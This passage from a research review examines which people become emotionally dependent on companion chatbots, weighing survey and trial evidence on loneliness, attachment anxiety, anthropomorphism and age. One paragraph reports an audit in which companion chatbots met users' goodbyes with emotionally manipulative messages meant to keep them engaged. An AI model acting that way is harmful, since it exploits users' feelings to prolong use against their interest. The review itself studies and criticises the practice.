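Because the study was cross-sectional, it can't show whether companionship use or unhappiness came first, but there are two reasons to suspect that unhappiness often did. First, three of the six questions in the well-being score are about loneliness, social support and belonging, so the lower scores of companionship users partly reflect the fact that people who lack company look for it. Second, the conversations with the most self-disclosure were often about emotional distress (61 percent) or suicidal thoughts (18 percent), and people in despair have more to disclose. A better test, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would randomly assign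 people to use a chatbot for companionship or for something else.

### Whether the lonely users are the dependent ones

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who used companion chatbots at least weekly. Their model explains about half of the variation in loneliness, but most of that has little to do with chatbots. The strongest predictors were neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel bad (standardized coefficient 0.36), and having a larger social network (−0.32), both of which would also help predict loneliness among people who have never used a companion chatbot.

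In the study, how much people used their chatbots was almost unrelated to how lonely they were. The coefficient for session length was 0.06 and not significant, and frequency of use was not correlated with loneliness. Problematic use was associated with loneliness (0.17), even after accounting for personality and social networks. Loneliness seems more closely tied to whether people can control their use than to how long they spend.

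The researchers then sorted users into seven profiles. The table shows each profile's average loneliness and problematic use, in standard deviations from the sample average.

| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Adjusted Moderate Users | 23% | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled Dependent Users | 18% | −0.24 | 0.75 |
| Lonely Light Users | 15% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
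| Lonely Moderate Users | 14% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| AI-Wary Light Users | 12% | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially Challenged Frequent Users | 11% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Disengaged Light Users | 8% | −0.01 | −0.56 |

The Fulfilled Dependent Users had the highest problematic use and the longest sessions of any profile, yet they were less lonely than average, had adequate social connections and reported that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. They made up more than half of the users in the two profiles with high problematic use. About two thirds of the users in the three lonely profiles were in groups whose problematic use was close to average. Using loneliness to identify dependent users would therefore miss many of them and raise unnecessary concern about many others.

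The Fulfilled Dependent Users may not need help. Like keen gamers, they may spend a lot of time on something and be happy. But the "dependent" label comes from a questionnaire adapted from research on problematic internet use, so they reported more trouble than other users, not just more enthusiasm. The claim that their social lives have improved also rests only on their own reports.

The division into seven profiles is weak. The silhouette score, a common check on such groupings, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people clearly resemble their own group more than the next closest one. Here it was −0.04, so many users could about as easily have been placed in a neighboring profile. It is safer to conclude that problematic use and loneliness often occur without each other than that there are seven kinds of user.

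In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (November 2026), Sahandi and Banks studied 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes, three quarters of them with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. They grouped people only by how they related to the AI, such as how close they felt to it and whether they thought it had feelings. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes had used loneliness and problematic use to form their groups, so those groups were almost certain to differ on both. Sahandi and Banks left loneliness out of the grouping, which makes their result a fairer test of whether loneliness is associated with a particular kind of relationship with AI.

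Grouping AI users into five profiles explained only 4 percent of the variation in their loneliness, compared with 34 percent of the variation in how close and cared for the AI made them feel. If anything, the most bonded users were the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point scale, while those who treated the AI most like a tool averaged 4.05.

The most bonded group had only about 30 people, and the study measured closeness, not dependence. The AI may have relieved their loneliness, or people who bond easily with others may also bond easily with software. Some may also have counted ChatGPT as company when they answered the loneliness questions. Even so, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that devoted chatbot users have nobody else.

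Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) measured dependence more directly in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. They surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited through online communities for AI companion users. They asked about failed attempts to cut back, irritation or anxiety when the companion was unavailable, and needing it to stay emotionally stable. People who saw their companion as more humanlike felt that it met more of their psychological needs, such as feeling accepted (0.57). People who felt this were more dependent (0.32).

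Loneliness strengthened the second of these links. The coefficient was 0.41 for users one standard deviation lonelier than average and 0.23 for those one standard deviation less lonely. A plausible reason is that lonely people who feel accepted by a chatbot may have nowhere else to feel accepted. But the effect is small, explaining less than one additional percentage point of the variation in dependence. It also came largely from 83 people whose main product the survey recorded only as "other". Among the 583 users of the five companion products the survey named, including Replika and Character.AI, the effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

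Loneliness had no significant direct link with dependence in this model (0.02). However, lonelier users were more likely to feel that the companion met their needs, and the model counts any dependence that arises this way under need satisfaction. Before accounting for other factors, the correlation between loneliness and dependence was 0.19, which means loneliness was associated with about 4 percent of the variation in dependence among these users. Because the survey covered only existing users, this figure excludes any effect loneliness had on whether people started using a companion.

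## Attachment style, personality and seeing the chatbot as a person

People who fear rejection in close relationships tend to report stronger bonds with chatbots and more trouble controlling their use. This link is much stronger among people who see the chatbot as humanlike. Results conflict for people who prefer to keep others at a distance. Most of this evidence comes from surveys that questioned people only once, so it can't show whether seeing a chatbot as humanlike leads to attachment or the reverse.

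### What attachment theory predicts

Psychologists developed attachment theory to explain how infants behave toward their caregivers. A toddler at a playground explores but keeps glancing back at her father. She runs to him when a dog barks, and cries if he leaves. In attachment theory, he is her secure base when she explores and her safe haven when she is frightened, and she tries to stay close to him. Adults often treat a partner similarly. They phone their partner after a bad day, or take a risky job because they know their partner will support them if it goes wrong.

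Researchers usually describe differences in adult attachment with two scores, one for anxiety and one for avoidance. People high in attachment anxiety agree with statements such as "I worry about being abandoned." People high in attachment avoidance have a lasting tendency to keep emotional distance and rely on themselves, and say they try not to get too close to a partner. Psychologists describe people with low scores on both as securely attached.

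In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas argues that companion chatbots serve all the functions of an attachment figure. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. He considers the evidence weakest for the secure base function, since few studies compare chatbots with other kinds of support. The review that Dolan describes disputes that these bonds are true attachment, but attachment theory may still predict who forms them.

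For anxious people, the prediction is fairly clear. Someone who asks her boyfriend every evening whether he still loves her may wear him out, and when he pulls away, her fear seems justified. A chatbot answers the fortieth request as patiently as the first. She gets relief each time, and nothing in the chatbot's behavior gives her a reason to stop asking. (A chatbot can still "leave" when the company changes or closes it, which might hit anxious people especially hard.)

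The theory is less useful for predicting how avoidant people will respond to chatbots. If they keep their distance because other people make demands and might hurt them, a chatbot should suit them well, since it needs nothing from them and they can close the app mid-conversation. But if they don't want much closeness, they should have little use for a companion. Either result would fit the theory, so neither would test it well.

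### Attachment anxiety and problematic use

*Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Heng and Zhang, 2025) is the most detailed test of the prediction about anxious people. Heng and Zhang recruited people through a Chinese survey platform and analyzed the answers of 504 adults (average age 22.5) who had used conversational AI. Participants answered six questions on attachment anxiety, four on their emotional bond with the AI, seven on how humanlike they found AI (such as "I think AI is alive") and six on problematic use.

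People who were more anxious reported more problematic use, with a correlation of 0.48. Anxiety was associated with about 23 percent of the variation in problematic use, compared with the 4 percent of the variation in dependence associated with loneliness among Chinese users of companion chatbots. Seeing AI as humanlike was more strongly correlated with problematic use, at 0.68.

Heng and Zhang also found that the two traits work together. Suppose two students, Mei and Jun, are equally afraid that their partners will leave them, and each opens a chatbot after an argument with her boyfriend. Mei thinks of it as a program that would say something kind to anybody. She finds "I'm here for you" pleasant to read, but she doesn't take it as a sign that anyone wants her, so she calls a friend. Jun feels that someone is there. She takes the same words as evidence that she matters to somebody, and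 the next time she is frightened she goes straight to the chatbot. Both students look for reassurance because they are anxious, but only Jun finds much of it in the chatbot, because she sees it as a person.

The published coefficients imply roughly the following average scores for problematic use, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| | Low attachment anxiety | High attachment anxiety |
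|---|---|---|
| Low tendency to see AI as humanlike | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| High tendency to see AI as humanlike | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Mei would score about 1.6 and Jun about 2.9. Compared with a relaxed friend who sees AI the same way, Mei would score only 0.2 points higher, while Jun would score about 0.6 points higher. Scores differ more between the rows than between the columns, so how humanlike people found AI mattered more than how anxious they were.

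Heng and Zhang report that anxiety did not predict problematic use among people like Mei, who have a low tendency to see AI as humanlike. The slope was 0.006 for this group and 0.171 for people with a high tendency. However, these slopes compare people whose emotional bonds with the AI are equally strong. Anxious people tended to have stronger bonds, and people with stronger bonds reported more problematic use. Including this indirect effect raises the slopes to about 0.10 and 0.42. By a rough calculation, the 0.10 is borderline statistically significant. The link between anxiety and problematic use is therefore much weaker among people who seldom see AI as human, but it may not be absent.

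People can be in Jun's group without believing that a chatbot is a person. A "high" score for seeing AI as humanlike was about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above the midpoint of 3.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The correlation between the emotional bond and problematic use was 0.80, high enough that the two questionnaires may partly measure the same thing. The paper's abstract also gives the sample as "fifty-four" people instead of 504, and its counts of men and women add up to 509. As Yan points out, the study identifies a group of related variables but does not establish that one leads to the next.

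In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and examined 19,930 messages from the 105 participants with usable chat histories. Users with more anxious attachment reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.40), such as feeling that it understood them. They also used emotional words, "I" and "me" more often in their messages. They did not send more messages than other users, so a company that looked only at how much people use ChatGPT would not notice them.

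Wang and colleagues read 100 messages from ten highly anxious users and found that 59 percent were requests for technical or homework help. Another 13 percent were self-expression, including "Can you please love me?" Among ten highly avoidant users, self-expression made up 7 percent of messages, and the published examples include a request to be drawn as a cartoon character. With only ten people in each group, one or two talkative users could account for the difference.

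Wang and colleagues' results don't support the statement in their introduction that anxious users showed increased dependence. They measured dependence with one question, about whether users worried about relying too heavily on ChatGPT for tasks, and neither attachment score significantly predicted the answer. Someone can also depend on ChatGPT without worrying about it, and the question was about relying on it for tasks rather than for comfort. The study therefore supports a link between attachment anxiety and emotional use, but provides little evidence about emotional dependence.

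There is little evidence on emotional dependence itself. Dagnino and colleagues found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI, but only three measured dependence as an emotional relationship, and anxious attachment correlated with it in only one of those. The researchers in the four-week ChatGPT trial did not report that people who become attached easily were more dependent.

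### Avoidant people

Several studies suggest that avoidant people bond less with chatbots. Cheng and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire on attachment to AI and tested it on 375 people. Attachment anxiety predicted more attachment to AI (0.44), and avoidance predicted less (−0.53). Wang and colleagues found that avoidant users trusted ChatGPT's information less than others did, but that avoidance was unrelated to emotional engagement.

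Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, seem to have found the opposite. In their survey of companion users, the questions on intimacy included statements such as "My AI companion cares deeply for me," and the scales for intimacy and loneliness both ran from 1 to 7. Overall, lonelier users felt slightly more intimacy, but the pattern differed by attachment style:

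| Attachment style | Approximate number of users | Change in intimacy for each additional point of loneliness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 153 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Avoidant | 28 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Anxious | 50 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Both anxious and avoidant | 46 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Loneliness was most strongly associated with intimacy with the chatbot among avoidant users. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that a chatbot offers these users closeness they can control, with little risk. The link was weak and not significant among purely anxious users, perhaps because they feel close to a companion whether or not they are lonely.

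The avoidant group had only about 28 people, too few to tell whether it differs from the anxious group. The abstract also reports that loneliness went with *less* intimacy among secure users, but this result was not statistically significant. Ciriello and colleagues' grouping is also puzzling. They say they split people at the median of each attachment score, but that would hardly ever put 55 percent of a sample in the secure group, which is low on both scores. Wang and colleagues also used median splits, and only 27 percent of their participants came out as secure.

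These findings could both be true. Cheng and colleagues asked whether avoidant people bond with AI more or less than others, while Ciriello and colleagues asked how much difference loneliness makes among people who already use a companion. Most avoidant people may have no interest in a companion, while a lonely minority find it easier to be close to a chatbot than to a person. Ciriello and colleagues recruited mainly in online communities for Replika users, where any avoidant people they reached would come from that minority.

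Interviews give some idea of what this minority might be like. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) describes interviews with seven ChatGPT users who were in romantic relationships. Three described themselves as secure, three as avoidant and one as a mixture. The secure students used ChatGPT to sort out their thoughts and still took their problems to their partners. One avoidant student generally didn't turn to their partner when emotions were highest but could always turn to the AI. Another participant thought it might serve as "a crutch so I don't have to be vulnerable to another human being."

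That is a plausible route to dependence, because a person who always takes difficult feelings to ChatGPT gets no practice at taking them to anyone else. But seven interviews are too few to show how common it is. The students also chose their own attachment labels after a short explanation of the theory, which may have influenced how they then described their use of ChatGPT. None of the seven called themselves anxious, so the interviews can't show how anxious and avoidant students differ.

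*The Influence of Attachment Style Variations on Problematic Use of AI Chatbots*, a survey with 534 valid responses, found that anxiously attached people tended to feel more empathy toward the chatbot and more social anxiety, both of which were associated with problematic use. Avoidant people felt no more empathy toward the chatbot than others did, and the link between their attachment style and problematic use was mainly explained by social anxiety. They may therefore overuse chatbots mainly because they find people difficult, without becoming especially fond of the chatbot.

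### Sociable people become attached too

According to the news site Silicon Canals, a 2026 survey in the journal *Technology in Society* found that people with larger social networks were more attached to chatbots. The researchers surveyed 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, and had expected people with small networks to be more attached. The result does not fit well with the idea, which attachment theory can suggest, that attached users are people whose human relationships have failed.

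One possible reason is that sociable people bond easily with anything that can converse. They may also hear more about chatbots from friends and so use them more. The result could also come from combining four countries, if people in one of them happen to have both larger networks and warmer feelings about chatbots. The national samples did differ meaningfully.

The strongest predictor of attachment in this survey was feeling emotionally supported by the chatbot, which included feeling less lonely and not feeling judged. This is close to circular, since most researchers consider finding comfort in a chatbot part of being attached to it. More attached people also reported many more signs of dependence, though this survey, too, was cross-sectional.

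osna.fm's *Chatbot Bonds* reports that 60 percent of participants used polite language with chatbots and 35 percent felt a chatbot's absence after not using it for a while. The researchers counted both as signs of attachment, but politeness is a weak sign because many people type "please" out of habit. About 21 percent named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets. This is more striking, but someone may confide in a chatbot because it won't repeat the secret to people they know.

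Other surveys give very different figures because their questions differ. In Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, a November 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults, only 6 percent said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. In a May 2026 Elon University survey, which covered only people who used AI for social or emotional purposes, 31 percent called their chatbot a friend. (Elon's report, *The Rise of AI Companions*, is unrelated to the Stanford study of Character.AI users, whose early version had the same title.) None of these figures estimates how many people are dependent.

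### Neuroticism and openness

Attachment style overlaps with broader personality traits, especially neuroticism. Yingjia Huang and Jianfeng Lan studied 103 Chinese users of companion apps such as Doubao and Xingye and found that more neurotic users felt more intimate with their chatbots (described in Petrova, 2025, *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*). One interviewee said of the chatbot, "He's always there, no matter what mood I'm in."

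Users who were more open to experience, meaning more imaginative and curious, also felt more intimacy with the chatbot. Their reasons seem different, since Huang and Lan say they treated the conversation as a kind of experimental play. A novelist who spends her evenings inventing scenes with a chatbot and a man who can't calm down without one could therefore get similar intimacy scores, though only the man's use sounds like emotional dependence.

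Huang and Lan's measure of intimacy makes this problem worse because it combines trust, attachment, self-disclosure, rapport and "addiction" in one concept. Trust and addiction contributed most, but Huang and Lan interpret addiction largely as daily habit. Average intimacy was low. With 103 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed weaker links with other traits. Neurotic people also tend to be lonelier and more distressed, so their bond with a chatbot may depend less on their personality than on how they feel at the time.

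### How seeing a chatbot as human could lead to dependence

Anthropomorphism most likely matters because it turns a chatbot's polite output into something that can satisfy a social need. When a chatbot says "I missed you today," a user who senses somebody behind the words may feel wanted and may want to hear it again tomorrow, while a user who sees only generated text has no reason to feel missed. This fits the survey by Liu and colleagues, in which more humanlike companions seemed to meet more of users' needs.

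Users who see a chatbot as a person may also find it harder to leave. De Freitas points out that people want to look after others as well as be comforted by them. He cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which responded to goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These messages kept people in the conversation for longer. A user who feels that leaving would hurt the chatbot has to abandon someone who seems to need her, as well as give up a source of comfort.

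The people Huang and Lan interviewed often attributed feelings to their chatbot while knowing it wasn't conscious, much as people cry over characters in a film. A warning that "this is an AI" may therefore have little effect on users who already know that.

Experiments show that beliefs about the other party affect closeness. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) describes two online studies in which people felt closest to an AI when they did not know it was one. According to Silicon Canals, 492 students took part in a 15-minute exercise with increasingly personal questions. Students who knew the answers came from an AI still felt some closeness, but less. This is good evidence that believing in a human partner produces closeness, but weaker evidence about Replika users, who know they are talking to software and differ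 only in how humanlike they find it.

### What the 21-day trial found about anthropomorphism

Guingrich and Graziano ran a 21-day trial in which participants either texted with Replika, knowing it was a chatbot, or played *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Of the 183 participants, 155 completed all 21 days, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the games group. The trial found no significant average effect on social health. On days 7, 14 and 21, the researchers also asked how humanlike participants found Replika or the games, for instance whether Replika was conscious of itself.

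Loneliness on the first day did not predict how humanlike people later found Replika (a correlation of 0.03). Wanting company, measured with statements such as "I want or need someone to talk to right now", did predict it (0.40). A plausible reason for the difference is that some people who have been lonely for years have stopped looking for company. Guingrich and Graziano also cite earlier research in which attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. People who wanted company did not find the word games more humanlike, so they weren't simply attributing minds to everything.

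Attitudes toward AI also predicted anthropomorphism. The researchers tested 29 characteristics measured on the first day as predictors. One model used 20 of them and explained 75 percent of the variation, but with fewer than four people per predictor, much of that is probably chance. A more conservative model used only six and explained 35 percent. Five of the six were beliefs or feelings about AI, such as thinking that AI can act on its own, and the sixth was wanting company. This suggests that people who already think highly of AI are more likely to see a chatbot as humanlike. *She's Like a Person but Better* similarly found that, among heavy users, Replika users had more positive perceptions of AI and ChatGPT users were more cautious.

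People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said that it had affected their social lives more (0.52), and they mostly described the effect as good. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to see Replika as humanlike, which makes it affect their relationships. This indirect route accounted for about 57 percent of the link between wanting company and reported social impact.

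The word-game results cast doubt on the second half of that chain. Players who attributed more human qualities to the games also said the games had affected their relationships more, and the estimated link was almost as strong as for Replika (0.31 and 0.30). Wordle is unlikely to have changed anyone's friendships by seeming human, so a simpler explanation is that some people give higher ratings to unusual statements of any kind, or are keener to tell researchers that a task affected them.

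The researchers also measured social health with 18 questions that didn't mention Replika, and people who found Replika more humanlike showed no significant difference on them. The trial therefore shows that anthropomorphism is associated with believing that a chatbot has improved one's relationships, but not that the relationships improved. None of these measures covered dependence, so the trial also doesn't show that anthropomorphism leads to it.

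After one and two weeks, people in the Replika group wanted company more, on average, than those who played word games (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5), but the difference was gone by day 21. If talking to Replika increases the wish for company, and that wish makes Replika seem more humanlike, the two effects could reinforce each other for a while. The difference could also be due to chance, since it was temporary and appeared on only one of several measures.

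### Which comes first

Seeing a chatbot as humanlike may result from growing fond of it, as may calling ChatGPT a friend in the four-week trial. Heng and Zhang's questionnaire can't rule this out, because it measures beliefs about AI rather than a general tendency to see minds in cars, computers or the weather. A user's answer to "I think AI is alive" may well change after many affectionate conversations with a chatbot.

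Some evidence suggests that use by itself can produce attachment. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* describes a five-week study of 149 people. The researchers encouraged 89 of them to use tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot for social and emotional conversations, and found significant increases in perceived attachment. Some people who look susceptible in a survey may therefore have used chatbots this way for longer.

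However, Guingrich and Graziano measured participants' wish for company and attitudes toward AI before participants knew which task they would get, so these can't have resulted from the three weeks with Replika. They also cite an experiment in which people attributed more of a mind to machines after being told they were likely to end up alone. So people don't see chatbots as human-like only because they have grown fond of a particular one. The influence probably runs in both directions, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to dependence.

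Attachment anxiety is less likely than anthropomorphism to result from chatbot use, because it develops early and is moderately stable. But Wang and colleagues note that it can change with new relationships, particularly in young adulthood. All of the participants in their study and most of those in Heng and Zhang's were young adults. Liu and colleagues, Heng and Zhang, and Huang and Lan all studied people in China, where different companion apps are popular, so their coefficients may not apply to middle-aged Americans who use Replika.

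To separate the possible causes, researchers could measure attachment style and general anthropomorphism in people who have never used a companion chatbot, randomly assign them either a more humanlike or a less humanlike one, and measure their dependence over several months. If Heng and Zhang are right about Mei and Jun, the more humanlike version should make anxiously attached people more dependent than others.

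## Age: adolescents, adults and older people

Young people are more likely than older people to turn to a chatbot for comfort. It is much less clear that they are more likely to become dependent on it, and in some adult samples, older participants scored slightly higher on dependence. Few studies have measured emotional dependence in adolescents, and almost nothing is known about young children or people with dementia.

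### How both findings could be true

One in five American adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Among all adults, the figure is one in ten (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Part of this gap may exist only because fewer older people use chatbots at all. In the same survey, 54 percent of adults under 30 had used one to search for information, compared with 20 percent of people aged 65 and over.

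The evidence on dependence is less consistent. The review by Dagnino and colleagues linked addiction-like use to being younger. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues initially reported very slightly more dependence among older participants, but the difference was uncertain.

Young people could appear more dependent than old people in one study and less dependent in another, depending on who is surveyed. Suppose 20 percent of people in their twenties and 5 percent of people in their seventies use a chatbot for company, and that 5 percent of the young users and 10 percent of the old ones become dependent. Then 1 percent of all people in their twenties are dependent, compared with 0.5 percent of all people in their seventies. A researcher who surveys the general population will find more dependence among the young, while one who surveys only people who use chatbots for company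 will find more among the old.

Older users might score higher because of which older people choose to use companion apps, rather than because age itself makes people susceptible. A 75-year-old man who installs one probably has a stronger reason than a student who tries it because her friends have it.

The ChatGPT trial, which required everyone to use the chatbot, found almost no age difference. That would be expected if age mostly affects who starts using chatbots. But the trial provides little evidence about people in their seventies and none about teenagers.

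### Comfort among younger and middle-aged adults

In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, Greenwood and Shang (2026) tested whether greater loneliness and insecurity in relationships explain young adults' greater interest in chatbots. The study included 361 American chatbot users, about half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54.

| Average score | Ages 18–24 | Ages 48–54 | Significant difference? |
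|---|---|---|---|
| How often they use chatbots (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | Yes |
| Comfort from chatbots (1–7) | 3.50 | 3.11 | Yes |
| Finding chatbots easier to deal with than people (1–7) | 4.01 | 3.75 | No |
| Attachment anxiety (1–5) | 3.01 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Loneliness (3–9) | 5.68 | 4.88 | Yes |

The younger group was lonelier, had more attachment anxiety and found chatbots more comforting. But after accounting for age group, neither loneliness nor attachment anxiety was significantly related to comfort or to how often people used chatbots. These two traits therefore don't explain the age difference in comfort in this sample. It may have another cause, such as young adults having more practice with chatbots.

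Loneliness and attachment anxiety were correlated with finding chatbots easier to deal with than people, but the correlations were small (0.11 and 0.15). The link with loneliness was significant only in the younger group. Greenwood and Shang treat this as tentative support for the idea that loneliness matters more for the young. The data don't support much more than that, because the difference between the two groups' slopes was not significant (p = 0.08).

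Even the younger group's average comfort rating was below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical young user did not find chatbots especially comforting. Greenwood and Shang did not measure dependence. They also surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell whether today's 20-year-olds will find chatbots less comforting by the time they are 50.

### How many teenagers use chatbots for company

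Estimates for American teenagers vary widely, mainly because researchers have asked about different things.

The highest figure comes from a survey of 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, announced the survey in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once, 52 percent used one at least a few times a month and 13 percent used one daily.

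The definition of a companion was broad. It covered "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" (Axios, *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks*, 2025), which could include ChatGPT and Claude as well as Character.AI and Replika. The researchers told teenagers to leave out homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions, according to a presentation by Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research. But the result was so high that Robb wondered whether some teenagers had counted ordinary chatbots anyway (Education Week, 2025). The 72 percent is therefore not a reliable measure of how many teenagers look to AI for friendship.

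Other researchers asked what teenagers use AI for, avoiding the word "companion". McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, found that 12 percent had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. In a survey by the Rithm Project, 18 percent used AI for personal and relational support, according to Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026). The newest figures are in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026.

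| Survey | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025, ages 13–17 | "AI companions," possibly including ChatGPT | 72% had ever used one |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025, ages 13–17 | Any chatbot, by purpose | 16% had used one for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
| Rithm Project, cited by Hopelab, teenagers | AI used for personal and relational support | 18% |
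| Common Sense Media, March 2026, ages 9–17 | Any AI, by purpose | 37% of AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems with it |

About 32 percent of all children in the 2026 survey had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, given that 86 percent used it. Half a year earlier, only 12 percent reported emotional support or advice. Use may have grown, but the wording of the questions probably matters too. A girl who asks ChatGPT how to answer an angry message from a friend has discussed a personal problem, but she may not think of the answer as emotional support.

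Most young people who discuss their feelings with AI do so occasionally. Five percent of young AI users did so every day, and another 8 percent did so weekly.

Few teenagers prefer AI to people. Futurism reports that 31 percent in the 2025 survey found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends, but this figure includes teenagers who like both equally. In 2026, Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first about feelings or personal problems, and 56 percent chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot.

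Few children would go to a chatbot first, but the share was higher among those who were unhappy or lonely. It was 16 percent among children who rated their happiness at 6 or below out of 10, compared with 2 percent among those who rated it at 9 or 10. It was 14 percent among children who often felt lonely, compared with 3 percent among those who hardly ever did. Even among the unhappy and lonely children, most would go to a person.

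The same survey found that 29 percent of young AI users showed at least one of three signs of "AI dependency," but this figure can't serve as an estimate of emotional dependence because only one of the signs is clearly about emotions. One sign was difficulty doing homework without AI. Another was expecting a month without AI to be hard, which could also be because of homework. The third was sometimes feeling that AI understands them better than most people do. Overall, 11 percent reported this feeling, compared with 22 percent of children who found it hard to make friends.

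### Why adolescents might be at greater risk

Researchers have suggested several reasons why adolescents might become dependent on chatbots more easily than adults, but most come from research on development or older technologies. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) points out that findings about adults' dependence on chatbots do not necessarily apply to adolescents either.

One reason is that younger adolescents may be quicker to see a chatbot as a person, because they are still learning to judge what others think and feel and know less about how AI works. Researchers have partly tested this with chatbots. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites studies in which younger adolescents attributed more human qualities to chatbots than older ones did, and some under 15 described them as friends. In its own experiment with 11- to 15-year-olds, younger participants trusted a friendly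 chatbot slightly more (the correlation between age and trust was −0.15). The paper does not report that the chatbot seemed more humanlike to them.

Adolescents are also unusually sensitive to what their peers think of them. A boy whose classmates have just left him out of a group chat may find it a relief to talk to something that will never exclude him. The evidence from chatbots is indirect. Adolescents with poorer relationships are more drawn to a chatbot that talks like a friend, but this doesn't show that adolescents are more sensitive to its appeal than lonely adults are.

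A third argument is that adolescents learn to deal with quarrels, rejection and apologies by going through them, and that chatbots could disrupt this learning. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes this concern among Arizona State University researchers, who also think that carefully designed chatbots could support emotional development. If chatbots do disrupt this learning, the harm might appear only years later, when a young adult finds people harder to deal with than chatbots and has more reason to depend on them. Researchers would have to follow adolescents into adulthood to test this.

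Some researchers also note that the adolescent brain is still changing in structure and function. This may well make adolescents more vulnerable to digital technology in general, but the studies of chatbot dependence described here did not measure brain development.

The argument that adolescents are at greater risk because they are still developing is plausible but largely untested. A more direct test would be to give adolescents and adults the same chatbot and the same dependence questionnaire.

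### Which adolescents prefer a chatbot that talks like a friend

Kim and colleagues asked 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to speak to them. In the "relational" version, the chatbot spoke like a friend, saying that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the "transparent" version, it was kind but less personal, and mentioned that AI doesn't have feelings.

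Among adolescents who gave a preference, 67 percent chose the friend-like chatbot, 14 percent chose the transparent one and 19 percent liked both equally. A smaller share of parents (53 percent) chose the friend-like chatbot. This is weak evidence of an age difference, because the paper is inconsistent about whether parents chose for their child or for themselves.

The adolescents felt that the friend-like chatbot was emotionally closer (3.6 compared with 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5) and more humanlike (4.0 compared with 3.3) than the transparent one. They probably also found it more helpful, as the average ratings were 4.29 and 3.88. Kim and colleagues report that the adolescents found both equally helpful, which would suggest that a company could make its chatbot less like a friend without making it seem less helpful. But with this many participants, a simple comparison of the averages would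 have been statistically significant. Kim and colleagues' test also adjusted for other characteristics, which may explain why its result was not.

Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot tended to report more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents tended to rate their family relationships as worse. On scales where 50 is average and the standard deviation is 10, they scored 51.3 for anxiety, compared with 44.9, and 46.6 for family relationships, compared with 51.9. Depression did not differ significantly, and differences in social isolation between the groups were too small to be reliable. Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot also had worse peer relationships than those who liked both chatbots, but not significantly worse than those who preferred the transparent one.

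Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, so these comparisons are imprecise. Because two thirds of the sample preferred the friend-like one, that preference can't identify a small group at risk. Participants read someone else's conversation for a few minutes, and nobody measured dependence. The experiment shows which adolescents find a friendly chatbot appealing, which may help predict who might start using one for comfort, but it doesn't show whether they would become dependent.

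### Whether distress comes before dependence

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022. Both surveys measured depression, anxiety and dependence on AI. The researchers tested whether depression and anxiety in spring predicted dependence in autumn, after accounting for dependence in spring. They also tested whether dependence in spring predicted depression and anxiety in autumn, after accounting for depression and anxiety in spring. Both tests adjusted for age, gender and family status, and the coefficients are standardized.

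| Measured in spring | Measured in autumn | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Dependence on AI | 0.10 |
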